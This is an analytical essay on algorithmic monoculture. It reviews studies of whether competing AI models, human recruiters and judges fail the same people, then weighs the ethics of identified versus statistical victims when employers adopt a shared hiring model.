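Language models may make hiring biases more uniform. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models from different providers choose repeatedly between two invented candidates for a vacancy. They found that 17.3% of candidates lost more often than they won with at least nine of the ten models. If each model's favourite had been picked by coin toss, the figure would have been about 1%. Most of the agreement probably reflected qualifications, as employers would want. But the models also tended to disfavour older applicants, and the share of candidates who lost this consistently was 20.1% in the older group and 14.5% in the younger. The experiment included no human recruiters, so the contrast with the firms studied by Kline and colleagues is indirect.

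### When human judges become more alike

Organisations that try to reduce noise make their human judges more like a shared model. US federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines from the 1980s until 2005, when the guidelines became advisory. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned to roughly its earlier level, and that the judges were happier. While the guidelines were binding, they protected defendants from unusually harsh judges, but any flaw in them applied in every federal courtroom.

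More uniform decisions are not necessarily more biased. In the hiring experiment, firms that called applicants back from fewer phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruiting, had much smaller racial gaps. Kline and colleagues suggest that these firms may have replaced individual employees' discretion with rules. This is only a correlation, but it is evidence against the idea that leaving decisions to many separate people protects minorities.

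Pressure or replacement can also make human judges' decisions more alike. In June 2026, immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases, according to TRAC. The immigration courts had lost 279 judges to firings and resignations over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, equivalent to about 38% of the number employed at the end of 2024. Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout 2021–2026, three-quarters had a higher denial rate in 2026 than in 2021, by 33 percentage points on average. Changes in policy and in the mix of cases may explain part of the rise, and a denial is not necessarily a mistake. But with a national grant rate of 5.5% in June, judges who granted at least half their claims can't have decided more than 11% of that month's cases, so most people with a sound claim no longer had much chance of being assigned a lenient judge.

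Human errors are therefore partly independent, to a degree that depends on the setting. Few studies measure the correlation directly by comparing people and models on the same cases, though one in dermatology does. H is most realistic for job seekers who can apply to many large firms that recruit separately. Where judges share a bias, as with bail in New York, or follow the same rules and superiors, they differ from a shared model only in degree. The difference also shrinks where each person gets only one judge and cannot appeal to another.

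## Do deployed models fail the same people?

Under M1 and M2, every employer uses the same model, so a second application can't help. In most markets, though, several companies sell competing products, so someone whom one product fails can try another. A woman whose phone keeps misunderstanding her accent can buy a different phone. Switching helps only if the competing products make mistakes on different cases.

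In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) checked whether commercial systems sold between 2020 and 2022 failed the same people. They used an existing audit that ran the same test files through companies' online services each year. The audit covered three tasks: judging whether a review is positive or negative, naming the emotion on a face, and recognising a spoken command. Each task had three competing systems, from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu, and three or four datasets, for 11 datasets in total.

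In every dataset, all three systems failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table shows four of the datasets. Multiplying the three error rates gives the figure for independent errors.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
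| Facial expressions | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Chinese food-delivery reviews | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

On average across the 11 datasets, when the most accurate of the three systems got a case wrong, both of the others also got it wrong about half the time. For the least accurate system, the figure was about a quarter. Customers therefore have a good chance of finding a product that works for them if a poor one fails, but few alternatives if the best one does.

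These were test files, so nobody lost a job because a program misread a face. Toups and colleagues also couldn't find out why the failures coincided, because the companies disclose little about how they build their systems. The systems may have shared training data, or some files may have been hard for any system.

### Who gains when a model improves?

Toups and colleagues found that when a deployed system improved, most of the benefit went to cases that at least one competitor could already handle. Waiting for better products may therefore do less for a person whom every system fails. The study looked at each time a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. Both competitors had also been wrong on 27% of the files that such a system had been getting wrong, but on only about 10% of the files it fixed.

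Amazon's system for judging reviews is an extreme example. Between 2020 and 2021, its error rate on the food-delivery reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points, a net 303 fewer misjudged reviews. It corrected its errors on 78 reviews that Baidu's and Google's systems also got wrong, but began to misjudge 78 others that both already got wrong, so the number of reviews that all three systems misjudged did not change.

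Some of this is unsurprising, because a file that three systems get wrong is probably harder to fix than a file that only one gets wrong. But a model's error rate can fall while one group gains nothing. If a new version of M2 corrected 200 mistakes outside G and none inside it, the error rate would fall from 10% to 8%, but the model would still reject 600 of the 1,000 people in G.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

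Each of those systems was built for one narrow task. Kim and colleagues asked the same question about language models, mainly using multiple-choice tests. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

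Sharing a developer or basic architecture had a modest effect, with each adding about seven percentage points to the rate of agreement on the larger leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more on the smaller one, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. Some pairs agreed inexplicably often. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

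This measure shows whether two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. A yes-or-no decision has only one wrong answer, so two mistaken models always agree, and the applicant's concern is how often both are mistaken about her. The results still suggest that the models share misconceptions, because models guessing at hard questions would have spread their answers across the options. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options may also attract more answers because they are closer to the truth.

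Their test with CVs is closer to hiring. Twenty models rated how well people suited particular jobs, and the researchers compared some of the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure may be too high, because any mistake in a human rating would make every model appear to err in the same direction.

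In the simulated market described earlier, such similar judgements left many applicants without an interview and reduced the advantage of applying widely. When each firm had one job to fill and all used the same model, an applicant who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find work as one who sent a single application. When firms ranked people at random, an applicant who sent 30 was about seven times as likely.

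### Have stronger models become less alike?

The newest models in the CV test dated from 2024. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems wrong (5.2%). In a smaller pool of 18 models, all failed the same five of 63 hard programming problems (7.9%).

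The many weak models in the pool of 67 don't inflate the result. Adding a model can't increase the number of questions that every model gets wrong, so the strongest models alone must have failed together on at least as many. The counts are small, however, and the answer key may be wrong on a few of the 17 questions. Models released since June may also have solved some of the 17.

The form of the question made a large difference. When 52 models answered 130 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model got each question right. Chen then asked 79 such questions without the options, and no model answered ten of them (12.7%) correctly. In a large pool, some model will usually pick the right option by luck. Such luck can help a job applicant, who gets an interview even if the model that recommends her misread her CV. It is less likely to help a patient with a rare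 disease, because a model has to come up with the diagnosis itself.

Most studies report only the correlation between pairs of models. As with the human screeners earlier, this can't show how often all of them fail, and Chen proved that the same holds for any group of three or more. Suppose three models each get half of all questions wrong, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter, exactly as chance would produce. There are at least two ways this could happen:

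- All three fail on a quarter of the questions, and on the rest they take equal turns at being the only one wrong.
- All three succeed on a quarter of the questions, and on the rest they take equal turns at being the only one right.

Every pair looks independent in both cases, but all three fail on a quarter of the questions in one case and on none in the other. When Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the pairwise correlations for the mathematics problems, it predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the problems, less than half the true figure.

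Pairwise figures are still useful for comparing suppliers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on picking the better of two answers. The leading commercial models were more accurate than open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, but they shared more of their errors. The correlation between errors averaged 0.42 for leading models from different companies, almost the same as the 0.40 between Google's own models. Between a leading model and an open-weight one, it was only 0.07. On this test, a buyer who went to another leading company for a second opinion would have gained almost no extra variety. An open-weight model would have added variety but been less accurate. The pattern was weaker on a second test, where Google's models shared about as many errors as the open-weight models did.

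Small models also tend to share errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. The correlation between two models' average errors was about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme values, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Kim and colleagues had found that family mattered, so it is unclear how much variety a buyer gains by changing supplier.

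An overall correlation can also mix two kinds of mistake. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that models' judgements can be more correlated on good cases than on bad ones, or the reverse. A qualified applicant only needs to know whether models wrongly reject the same people. If the overall correlation is high mainly because models wrongly accept the same weak candidates, it does her no harm.

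### What happens to job applicants?

The pymetrics data remain the best evidence about real people. Of the 35,712 people who applied for four posts, 10% were recommended for none of them. If every application had independently had the average 42% chance of failing, about 3% would have been. Among people who applied for ten posts, 4% got no recommendation, compared with an expected 0.02% or so, but this group had only 522 people, so the 4% is about 21 people.

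Most of these applicants faced different models, but the models all used scores from largely the same games. A low score in a game that many of the models weighted heavily could therefore count against someone repeatedly.

Bommasani and colleagues tested 495 models on 939 applicants, and even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models. Finding those 52 would be hard in practice, so the researchers also simulated people who applied only for posts that attracted similar applicants. These people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent. For a qualified applicant, this result is worse than H but much better than M1 or M2.

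Language models may agree more closely than that. In the experiment by Bone and colleagues described earlier, models chose between pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers found that 17.3% of candidates lost more often than they won with at least nine of the ten models, which they call systemic exclusion. These models were *post-trained*, meaning they had been trained further to follow instructions and give useful answers. The figure was 5.6% for their *base* versions, which had only learned to predict text.

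Most of the increase came from models agreeing more about qualifications. The researchers made eight versions of one candidate in each pair, changing only the name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex and age. A model's average result across the eight versions shows how it rated the candidate's skills, degree and career, and the differences between versions show how it responded to race, sex and age. With post-training, the correlation between two models rose by an average of 0.38 for qualifications and 0.09 for race, sex and age. The post-trained models also gave more weight to how well a candidate matched the vacancy.

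Much of this exclusion may therefore be correct. Rejecting a candidate who keeps losing to stronger rivals is not a mistake, and because the candidates were invented, nobody can say which of them would have done the job better. The 17.3% counts rejections whether or not they were mistakes, so it can't be compared with the 10% of qualified applicants whom M1 and M2 turn away.

The differences between groups are harder to defend, because the eight versions of a candidate had the same skills and work history. With the post-trained models, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% for the most favoured combination of race, sex and age to 21.7% for the least favoured. Age accounted for most of the difference. Post-training reduced older candidates' chances of selection by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones, with a shift in the same direction in eight of the ten model families. Post-training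 also widened the gap in exclusion rates between the most and least favoured groups from 5.4 to 9.5 points. However, the ratio of the two rates fell from nearly three to less than two, because exclusion became more common for everyone.

The level of exclusion also depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. When the models rated one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rose from under 1% in every group with the base models to between 47% and 55% with the post-trained ones. Older candidates again did worse. All ten models had open weights and were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

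### People and models on the same cases

None of these results shows whether human judges would have spread their mistakes more widely. Toups and colleagues made that comparison with 656 photographs of skin lesions. Two dermatologists and two models (published in 2017 and 2020) each judged whether the lesions were malignant, and biopsies established the correct answers.

Both dermatologists were right about 356 lesions and both were wrong about 155. If their errors had been independent, they would both have been wrong about at most 79. When one dermatologist was wrong, the other was wrong too about two times in three. These counts imply a correlation of at least 0.5 between their errors. In the applicant example, using the same curve as earlier, human screeners with a correlation of 0.5 shut out 342 people, compared with almost nobody under H.

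The two models also failed together more often than chance would predict, but the effect was weaker than for the dermatologists and varied with skin tone. For the darkest skin tones, both models got an image wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. For the lightest, the figure was 1.5 points lower than independent errors would produce. A second model would therefore have been less useful as a check for patients with dark skin. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone, but their outcomes were more homogeneous than the models' in every skin-tone group.

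With only two judges of each kind, the study can't show what dermatologists or models in general would do. A third dermatologist might have caught many of the 155 mistakes, or hardly any. Splitting the images by skin tone leaves an average of about 220 in each group, so the 8.2-point excess amounts to roughly 18 images. The dermatologists also had only a photograph, and couldn't examine the patient or ask about the lesion's history. Still, the study shows that two experts can have more of their errors in common than two models do, so we can't assume that human mistakes are scattered.

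Other comparisons point the other way. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to detect AI-generated images among 999 pieces of possible legal evidence. Correlations in which images they got right ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, and from 0.26 to 0.34 between people and individual models. A human check would therefore add more variety to the judgments than a second model would, but these figures don't show whether two people would miss the same fakes.

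*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but this comes from earlier research on other questions. When an unlikely event happens, sensible forecasters all err in the same direction, so human errors might also have been more correlated on those 568 questions.

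### Who is failed?

Some of the people whom every model fails would be hard for anyone to judge. In one of the emotion datasets, ten people labelled each face, and the more they disagreed, the more often all three commercial systems were wrong. Skin lesions showed a similar pattern. The two models' errors looked independent on images that both dermatologists got right, but on images that both dermatologists got wrong, the models failed together more often than chance would predict. Replacing a dermatologist with a model might not deprive patients like these of a second chance at a correct diagnosis, because another dermatologist might also have been wrong.

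But the emotion-recognition systems also failed on the same faces when all or nearly all of the human labellers agreed about them. Replacing people with models could introduce these failures.

Others belong to groups that an auditor could name in advance, such as older candidates and patients with dark skin. There were also racial differences in the pymetrics data. US regulators look more closely at a hiring test if one group passes at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. Across all posts, no racial group fell below that threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each post separately, Black applicants fell below it in 10.6% of posts and Asian applicants in 5.3%. Nearly a third of Black applicants had applied for at least one post where their group fell below the threshold. These differences in rejection rates are not necessarily differences in error rates.

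In the study by Bone and colleagues, race, sex and age accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices. Many of the people whom models repeatedly reject may have nothing in common that an auditor would think to look for.

No study has yet measured both how many qualified people every human screener would reject and how many every model would reject. Those two numbers would settle the comparison between H and a shared model. To get them, researchers would need several recruiters and several models to assess the same applicants, and they would need to know which applicants could do the job. Employers rarely learn this about people they reject, so some employers would have to hire a random sample of those people.

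## Does it matter that the victims can be foreseen?

An auditor could name in advance some of the groups that models repeatedly misjudge, such as older job candidates. Critics consider this a fault of the models, but it isn't obvious why being foreseeable makes the mistakes worse. An applicant who is wrongly rejected loses the same job whether or not anyone predicted it. Economists and philosophers have argued about a similar puzzle for more than fifty years, mostly using examples about saving lives.

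The economist Thomas Schelling started the debate in 1968. He wrote that many strangers will send small sums to a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, but few will give money when they hear that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate and slightly more patients will die. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) reviews philosophers' later attempts to justify this preference.

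In the mine case described earlier, rescuing the trapped miner and improving safety for the other 100 would each save about one life. Stefánsson explains that preferring the rescue is puzzling because, if the mine stays unsafe, we should expect another miner to be trapped later, and his life matters just as much.

However, the trapped miner differs from the others in several ways. Rescuers know who he is, he is in danger now, and he will certainly die without help. An employer can describe a person in group G but hasn't identified her. She is in no danger from M2 until somebody adopts it, and even then her risk of wrongful rejection is 60%. Whether the argument for helping the miner also applies to her depends on which of these differences matter.

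### Degrees of identification

Schelling contrasted a known person with one whose identity the decision-maker doesn't know. But the applicant example includes several ways of not knowing who someone is.

| Degree of identification | Example |
|---|---|
| Known by name | The 996 people M2 rejects, once an employer has run it on every file |
| Known by description | People in G, once tests have shown that M2 rejects 60% of them |
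| Already fixed but unknown | The 999 people M1 rejects, before anyone has run it |
| Not yet fixed | The people whom human screeners will reject under H |

Żuradzki also distinguishes two kinds of case in which nobody can identify the victims, even afterwards. In the first, there is a fact about who they are, but people have no way to discover it. In the second, there may be no such fact. After a mass vaccination, for instance, it may be undetermined who would have died without it. Żuradzki calls people "statistical" only in the second kind of case, and notes that he knows of no experiment that has separated the two.

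With a shared model, an employer can come close to naming the victims in a foreseeable subgroup, rather than only describing them. M2 always gives the same answer about the same file, so its 600 victims in G are fixed as soon as the files exist. The employer can list them at almost no cost by running the model before it announces any decisions, though in real hiring the list would mix qualified people with unqualified ones. Nobody can make such a list for human screeners, whose decisions may depend on who reads a file and on what day.

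M1's victims are just as fixed as M2's, but no useful description covers them. An argument about identification could therefore count against M2 in particular if it concerns describing the victims, or against both models compared with H if it concerns the fact that the victims are already fixed.

### Reasons to favour identified victims

The philosopher Norman Daniels at first thought the preference for identified victims had no moral force. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, Daniels (2012) explains that arguments on both sides persuaded him that reasonable people can disagree about it. One of his examples compares Terry Q., who lies injured in a wrecked car, with the person who, going by traffic records, will probably be in a similar accident tomorrow. Daniels adds that rescuers needn't know the victim's name. This seems right for the miner too, since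 the case for digging him out would be just as strong if the shift records were lost and nobody knew which man was underground.

According to Żuradzki, Daniels favours the identified victim mainly because he thinks concentrated risk matters morally. Suppose that without help Alice will die, and so will one of four other women. A rescuer can save either Alice or whichever of the four would otherwise die. Each choice saves one life, but Alice faces certain death while each of the others has a 75% chance of surviving without help. Daniels thinks this is a reason to save Alice, and a stronger one the more people share the other risk. If 100 women shared it, each would face a risk of only 1%.

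In the applicant example, this counts against M2, which moves risk from everyone else onto people in G. M1 lowers the risk for both groups, so concentrated risk seems to be no reason to object to it.

But that result depends on how much the employer has found out. If it runs M1 on every file in advance, it learns that 999 people face a 100% risk and the other 9,001 face none. M1's risks now look as concentrated as M2's, although the test has changed nobody's result. An employer could also avoid the objection by never running the test. Żuradzki raises a similar problem for ex ante contractualism, the view that a policy must be justifiable to each person given the risks they face beforehand. On such views, whether a decision was right may depend on how keen the decision-maker was to learn who would be harmed.

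The philosopher Caspar Hare questions whether chances matter in themselves. Someone who dies is not much better off for having had a good chance of living. Likewise, it doesn't help a rejected applicant to learn that her risk was only 20%. Stefánsson disagrees, and argues that increasing someone's chance of survival usually has more moral value when that chance starts out low.

Żuradzki also describes a case where concern for fair chances works against the identified person. Five men will die unless someone acts. A rescuer can save Anthony, or save one of the other four without knowing which. Saving Anthony leaves the other four with no chance, while the second option gives each of them a 25% chance and leaves only Anthony with none. If spreading chances matters, the rescuer should choose the second option. So Daniels's argument supports identified people only when the risk is concentrated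 on them.

Present danger may be another reason. Under the *rule of rescue* in healthcare, doctors and funders should save identified people in imminent danger of death, even when the money would do more good elsewhere. This became a practical dispute over AIDS in Africa, where a limited budget could save more lives through prevention than by treating people who were already ill. In 2009, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued for prevention because "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved". The philosopher Johann Frick and others replied that fairness can require giving priority to people who are sick now, even if fewer people survive overall.

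Frick's reply applies only weakly to people in G before an employer has chosen a model, because none of them is yet in trouble. It applies better later. Suppose nine employers that use M2 have rejected a qualified woman and she is about to apply to the tenth. She is in something like the miner's position, and the tenth employer could help her by having a person read her file.

### Reasons to count all victims equally

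Brock and Wikler argue that a life saved has the same value whether or not anyone can say whose life it is. For a single decision, this means that only the number of wrongful rejections matters in the applicant example. H wrongly rejects 2,000 people and the models about 1,000 each, so either model is better than H, and the two models are almost equally good.

Otsuka, in *Risking Life and Limb*, explains how to apply this idea when harm is uncertain. The complaint against a harm should be weaker if the harm is unlikely, but Otsuka measures likelihood by the chance that *someone* will suffer the harm, not by the much smaller chance that any particular person will. So not knowing who the victim will be hardly weakens the case for preventing the greater harm, even if there is no fact about who it will be.

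This approach gives different results for one employer and for ten. With one employer, someone will almost certainly be wrongly rejected under any arrangement, so there is no discount for uncertainty, and H's larger number of wrongful rejections counts against it. With ten employers, the chance that anyone will be shut out by all of them is about one in 1,000 under H, while under M1 or M2 it is certain that someone will be. The complaint against total exclusion therefore has almost no weight under H and full weight under either model. It doesn't matter in either case that M2's victims are easier to describe than M1's.

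Hare takes a position between these views. He argues that, other things being equal, we should concentrate good effects and spread out bad ones. In Alice's case, suppose it is truly undetermined which of the other four women would die without help. Helping them then does nobody a very large good, because it raises each woman's chance of survival from 75% to 100%. Saving Alice raises hers from zero, so Hare would save her. But he intends this only as a tie-breaker between equal numbers of lives, and says that the obligation to aid two merely statistical people is stronger than the obligation to aid one identified person.

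If Hare's principles extend to job applications, and if the human screeners' errors are undetermined, H spreads a bad effect thinly over 10,000 people, while each model does something worse to about 1,000. That favours H, but H has slightly more than two victims for each victim of M1 or M2, so we should still use a model for a single decision. Hare's principles also give no reason to prefer M1 or M2 over the other, because both models' victims are already fixed.

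Żuradzki objects that Hare's view makes moral reasons depend too much on physics. Suppose a company adds randomness to its hiring model so that the same applicants don't always lose out. Ordinary software generates randomness with a formula whose output looks random but is fixed in advance, while a special device could use a truly undetermined quantum event. On Hare's view, the choice between them could change how strong the employer's moral reasons are, although no applicant would notice any difference.

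Żuradzki finds all the arguments for giving identified people priority unconvincing, and asks why a public official should favour someone because of a surname, an identity number or a genotype. Such facts have no bearing on how much a person needs help, and the same seems true of a gap in a career.

But the description can also matter because the employer can use it to find the avoidable mistakes. Suppose the employer uses M2 for everyone outside G and sends the files from G, only a tenth of the total, to its human screeners. Wrongful rejections in a single decision fall from 996 to 596, with 396 outside G and 200 inside it. With M1, the same change would slightly increase mistakes, from 999 to 1,019, because M1 already makes slightly fewer mistakes in G than the humans do.

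Even someone who counts every victim equally therefore has a reason to care that M2's victims share a description, because the shared description makes about 400 of the mistakes preventable. This reason doesn't depend on whether anyone feels more strongly about known victims, but it applies only if the description can be used to reduce mistakes. Whether an employer deserves more blame for harm it foresaw is a separate question.

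### Choosing whom to expose

Most of these arguments are about whom to rescue, whereas an employer choosing a model decides whom to expose to mistakes. Żuradzki treats reluctance to harm identified people as a second form of the preference, though psychologists have less evidence for it. In an example the philosopher John Broome discussed in 1978, people object much more strongly to a construction project that endangers particular individuals than to one that will almost certainly kill someone nobody can name beforehand.

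Both M2 and human screeners expose people to mistakes, and human screeners make more of them. The employer will wrongly reject some qualified applicants either way, and its choice affects only how many it rejects and who they are. So although an employer that uses M2 would be causing harm to people in G, unlike someone who leaves a miner underground, that difference is not by itself a reason to keep human screeners.

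Suppose the employer switches from H to M2. On average, about 1,801 applicants now pass whom a human screener would have rejected, and 797 fail whom a human screener would have passed. The employer can list all 996 people M2 rejects, though it can't tell which 199 or so of them would have failed under H anyway. It can't name any of the roughly 1,801 people who gained, because nobody knows which files the human screeners would have misjudged.

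A rejected person in G may therefore find others like herself, hire a lawyer or talk to a journalist, while someone who gained from the switch will never know it. If officials gave extra weight to victims they could identify, they would be more lenient towards systems whose mistakes are hard to trace, and organisations would have a reason not to test their models. This is a serious problem with treating identification as important in itself, but it doesn't arise if descriptions matter because they help prevent mistakes.

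### Do people care more about identified victims?

If the preference is only a quirk of human psychology, it might explain why M2 seems worse than M1 without showing that M2 is worse. The experimental evidence for the preference is weaker than its fame suggests.

*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reports experiments that identified victims without describing them. In the first, participants who had kept a sum of money could share it with others who had lost theirs, and they gave more when a number had already determined who would receive the gift than when the draw was still to come. In the second, people gave more to build a house for a needy family when told that the charity had already selected the family than when told that it would select one later, though nobody learned who the family was. These experiments compare victims who are already fixed with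 victims who are not, and the shared models and H differ in the same way.

In the best-known experiments, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006, *Sympathy and callousness*) paid people $5 to complete a survey and then let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and read her story, while others read statistics about hunger in Africa. In the first study, with 121 people, the average gift was $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 for the statistical victims. A short lesson about the preference for identifiable victims made people less generous overall, because it cut gifts for Rokia to $1.36 but barely changed gifts for the statistical victims. In another study, with 159 people, adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43.

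Later research has cast doubt on the basic finding. Maier, Wong and Feldman tried to replicate it and found no support for it. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the attempt as failed, with identification explaining between 0 and 0.3% of the variation in people's responses. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) had already combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered. Maier and colleagues reanalysed those studies, found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and put the correlation at 0.002.

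Even the more favourable analysis found a reliable effect mainly for single victims, and for appeals with features such as a photograph of a child in poverty. The people in G are a group and have no such photograph. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) comes closer to their situation. Its ten studies, with 9,187 people, tested seven features that might affect which medical project people support. In two of the studies, people chose between patients with and without identifying details, and they did not prefer to save one identified patient over three unidentified ones.

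They did prefer a project that would start immediately and save four patients over one that would start a year later and save six. This suggests that sympathy for the trapped miner may have more to do with the urgency of his situation than with knowing who he is. If so, that sympathy doesn't carry over to a group that a model might harm next year.

Stronger emotion also doesn't always lead to action. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports experiments in which identifying a child made people feel more but did not make them more willing to donate. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. People may be moved by the story of Kyle Behm, the applicant whom one hiring algorithm rejected repeatedly, but be no more willing to act than if they had read a table of error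 rates.

The proportion of victims may also affect how people see a described group. Small and colleagues report that people respond more strongly to the share of a group that suffers than to the number of victims. Ten deaths cause great concern in a community of 200 but little in a country of many millions. On this account, a single identified victim gets so much sympathy partly because she makes up her whole group.

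Describing G changes the denominator in the same way. M2's 600 victims in G are 6% of all applicants but 60% of the people with long career gaps, and the larger figure probably sounds much worse. Erlandsson found that people who saw only one project could judge a proportion more easily than any other feature. Some of the discomfort with M2 may therefore come from the choice of denominator. But 60% is also the risk that each person in G faces, given what the employer knows about her, so the figure matters beyond how it sounds.

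### How people react to machine errors

People may also judge a model's mistakes differently because a machine made them. *Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, of what people conclude about one AI system after another has failed. One study used the true story of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 after an algorithm recalculated her needs. Half the participants read that an algorithm had done this and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

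The same pattern appeared in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. Knowing more about AI, as measured by a 16-question test, made no difference. People seem to generalize because they think of AI systems as more alike than human officials. When the researchers told participants that states used different contractors and that the algorithms had very little in common, they expected the second algorithm to fail only about as often as a second person.

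This can affect whether people claim what they are owed. Some parents and expectant parents read about an algorithm's mistakes with a family benefit, while others read the same story about a person. Those who read about the algorithm were less willing to apply for the benefit in their own state, if it used an algorithm, than those who read about the person. If people in G reacted this way to news about M2, some might stop applying, and a count of wrongful rejections would not include them.

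In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found in four experiments that people generalize more from an AI's error than from a comparable human one, apparently because they believe AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

People judge machines more harshly than humans in some respects but not in others. In *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* (Scientific American), César Hidalgo reports dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans judged the same act by a person or by a machine. They judged people largely by their intentions and machines by the results, so they were less forgiving of machines when harm was accidental. But in a 250-person experiment, Qin, Zhou and Zhong's *Why human mistakes hurt more* found that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the errors were serious or minor. People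 can be angrier with a human official and still expect the next algorithm to cause more trouble.

### Is this only prejudice?

Generalizing from a mistake is correct when the systems are copies of one model, because an applicant M2 rejects for one employer will also be rejected by every other employer that uses it. But the participants in Longoni and colleagues' studies did not know whether the two states used the same system. US agencies often buy from different contractors or build their own software, so the researchers say that the belief in AI's uniformity is "not necessarily grounded in practice". The results described earlier give the belief some support, though. Competing commercial systems often failed on the same cases, so it is not foolish to expect a second algorithm to have problems like the first one's, even if it comes from a different supplier.

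People who expect a second human official to be free of the first one's faults may be too optimistic, especially if both officials follow the same rules. The two dermatologists in the skin-lesion study shared more of their errors than the two models did, and asylum judges under the same political pressure became harsher together.

The experiments also dealt only with whether another system would make mistakes, not whether it would make them about the same people. Kentucky's algorithm could have a high error rate and still approve everyone the Arkansas algorithm wrongly refused. For those applicants, that would be much better than a more accurate algorithm that refused them again.

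People who believe AI can't learn are partly right, because a shared model repeats a mistake until someone changes the model or the file. A human screener might notice the mistake, or might repeat it for thirty years. But when a developer corrects a shared model, every office that installs the update gets the correction at once, which no training course could achieve with thousands of separate recruiters.

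In Longoni and colleagues' studies, human supervision removed the difference. People rated an algorithm's risk of error at 5.39 when it made the final decision, but at 4.30 when it assisted a person who made the decision. Whether that trust is justified depends on what the person does. If an independent screener with H's 20% error rate reread every file that M2 rejected, wrongful rejections would fall from 996 to about 199. If the screener approved M2's decisions without checking them, all 996 would still be rejected.

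## Can fewer errors in total justify a higher risk for some?

An employer that replaces human screeners with M2 halves its mistakes but triples the risk for people with long career gaps. To isolate this trade-off, suppose each applicant gets only one decision, so that the arrangements differ only in how many mistakes they produce and who bears the risk.

| Change | Risk for each person in G (1,000) | Risk for each other applicant (9,000) | Expected wrongful rejections |
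|---|---|---|---|
| From H to M1 | falls by 2 points | falls by 10.9 points | 1,001 fewer |
| From H to M2 | rises by 40 points | falls by 15.6 points | 1,004 fewer |

One answer is that only expected harm counts. As noted earlier, this favours either model over H and hardly distinguishes between the two models.

Keeping H instead of M2 would prevent 400 wrongful rejections in G but cause 1,404 among everyone else. H would be better overall only if a wrongful rejection in G counted for more than 3.5 times as much as one elsewhere, and a defender of H has to justify that difference to the 1,404 people whose losses would count for less.

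People who didn't know their own group would also choose M2 out of self-interest. Someone who knows only that a tenth of applicants belong to G faces a 20% risk under H and just under 10% under M2. Real applicants know whether they have a career gap, but many models will judge them over a lifetime, and those who do badly under one may do well under the next. A policy of always choosing the most accurate system could therefore lower everyone's risk in the long run. This defence is weaker if models keep misjudging the same people, and the language models in the hiring experiment described earlier did tend to disfavour older candidates.

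An employer also cannot avoid trade-offs by refusing to impose risks, since H imposes a 20% risk on everybody. Fried (2012) points out in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that hardly any conduct is certain to cause harm. Even someone who aims a gun and pulls the trigger may have forgotten to load it. Almost every moral question about harm is therefore a question about risk, and Fried argues that answering such questions requires weighing some people's losses against other people's gains.

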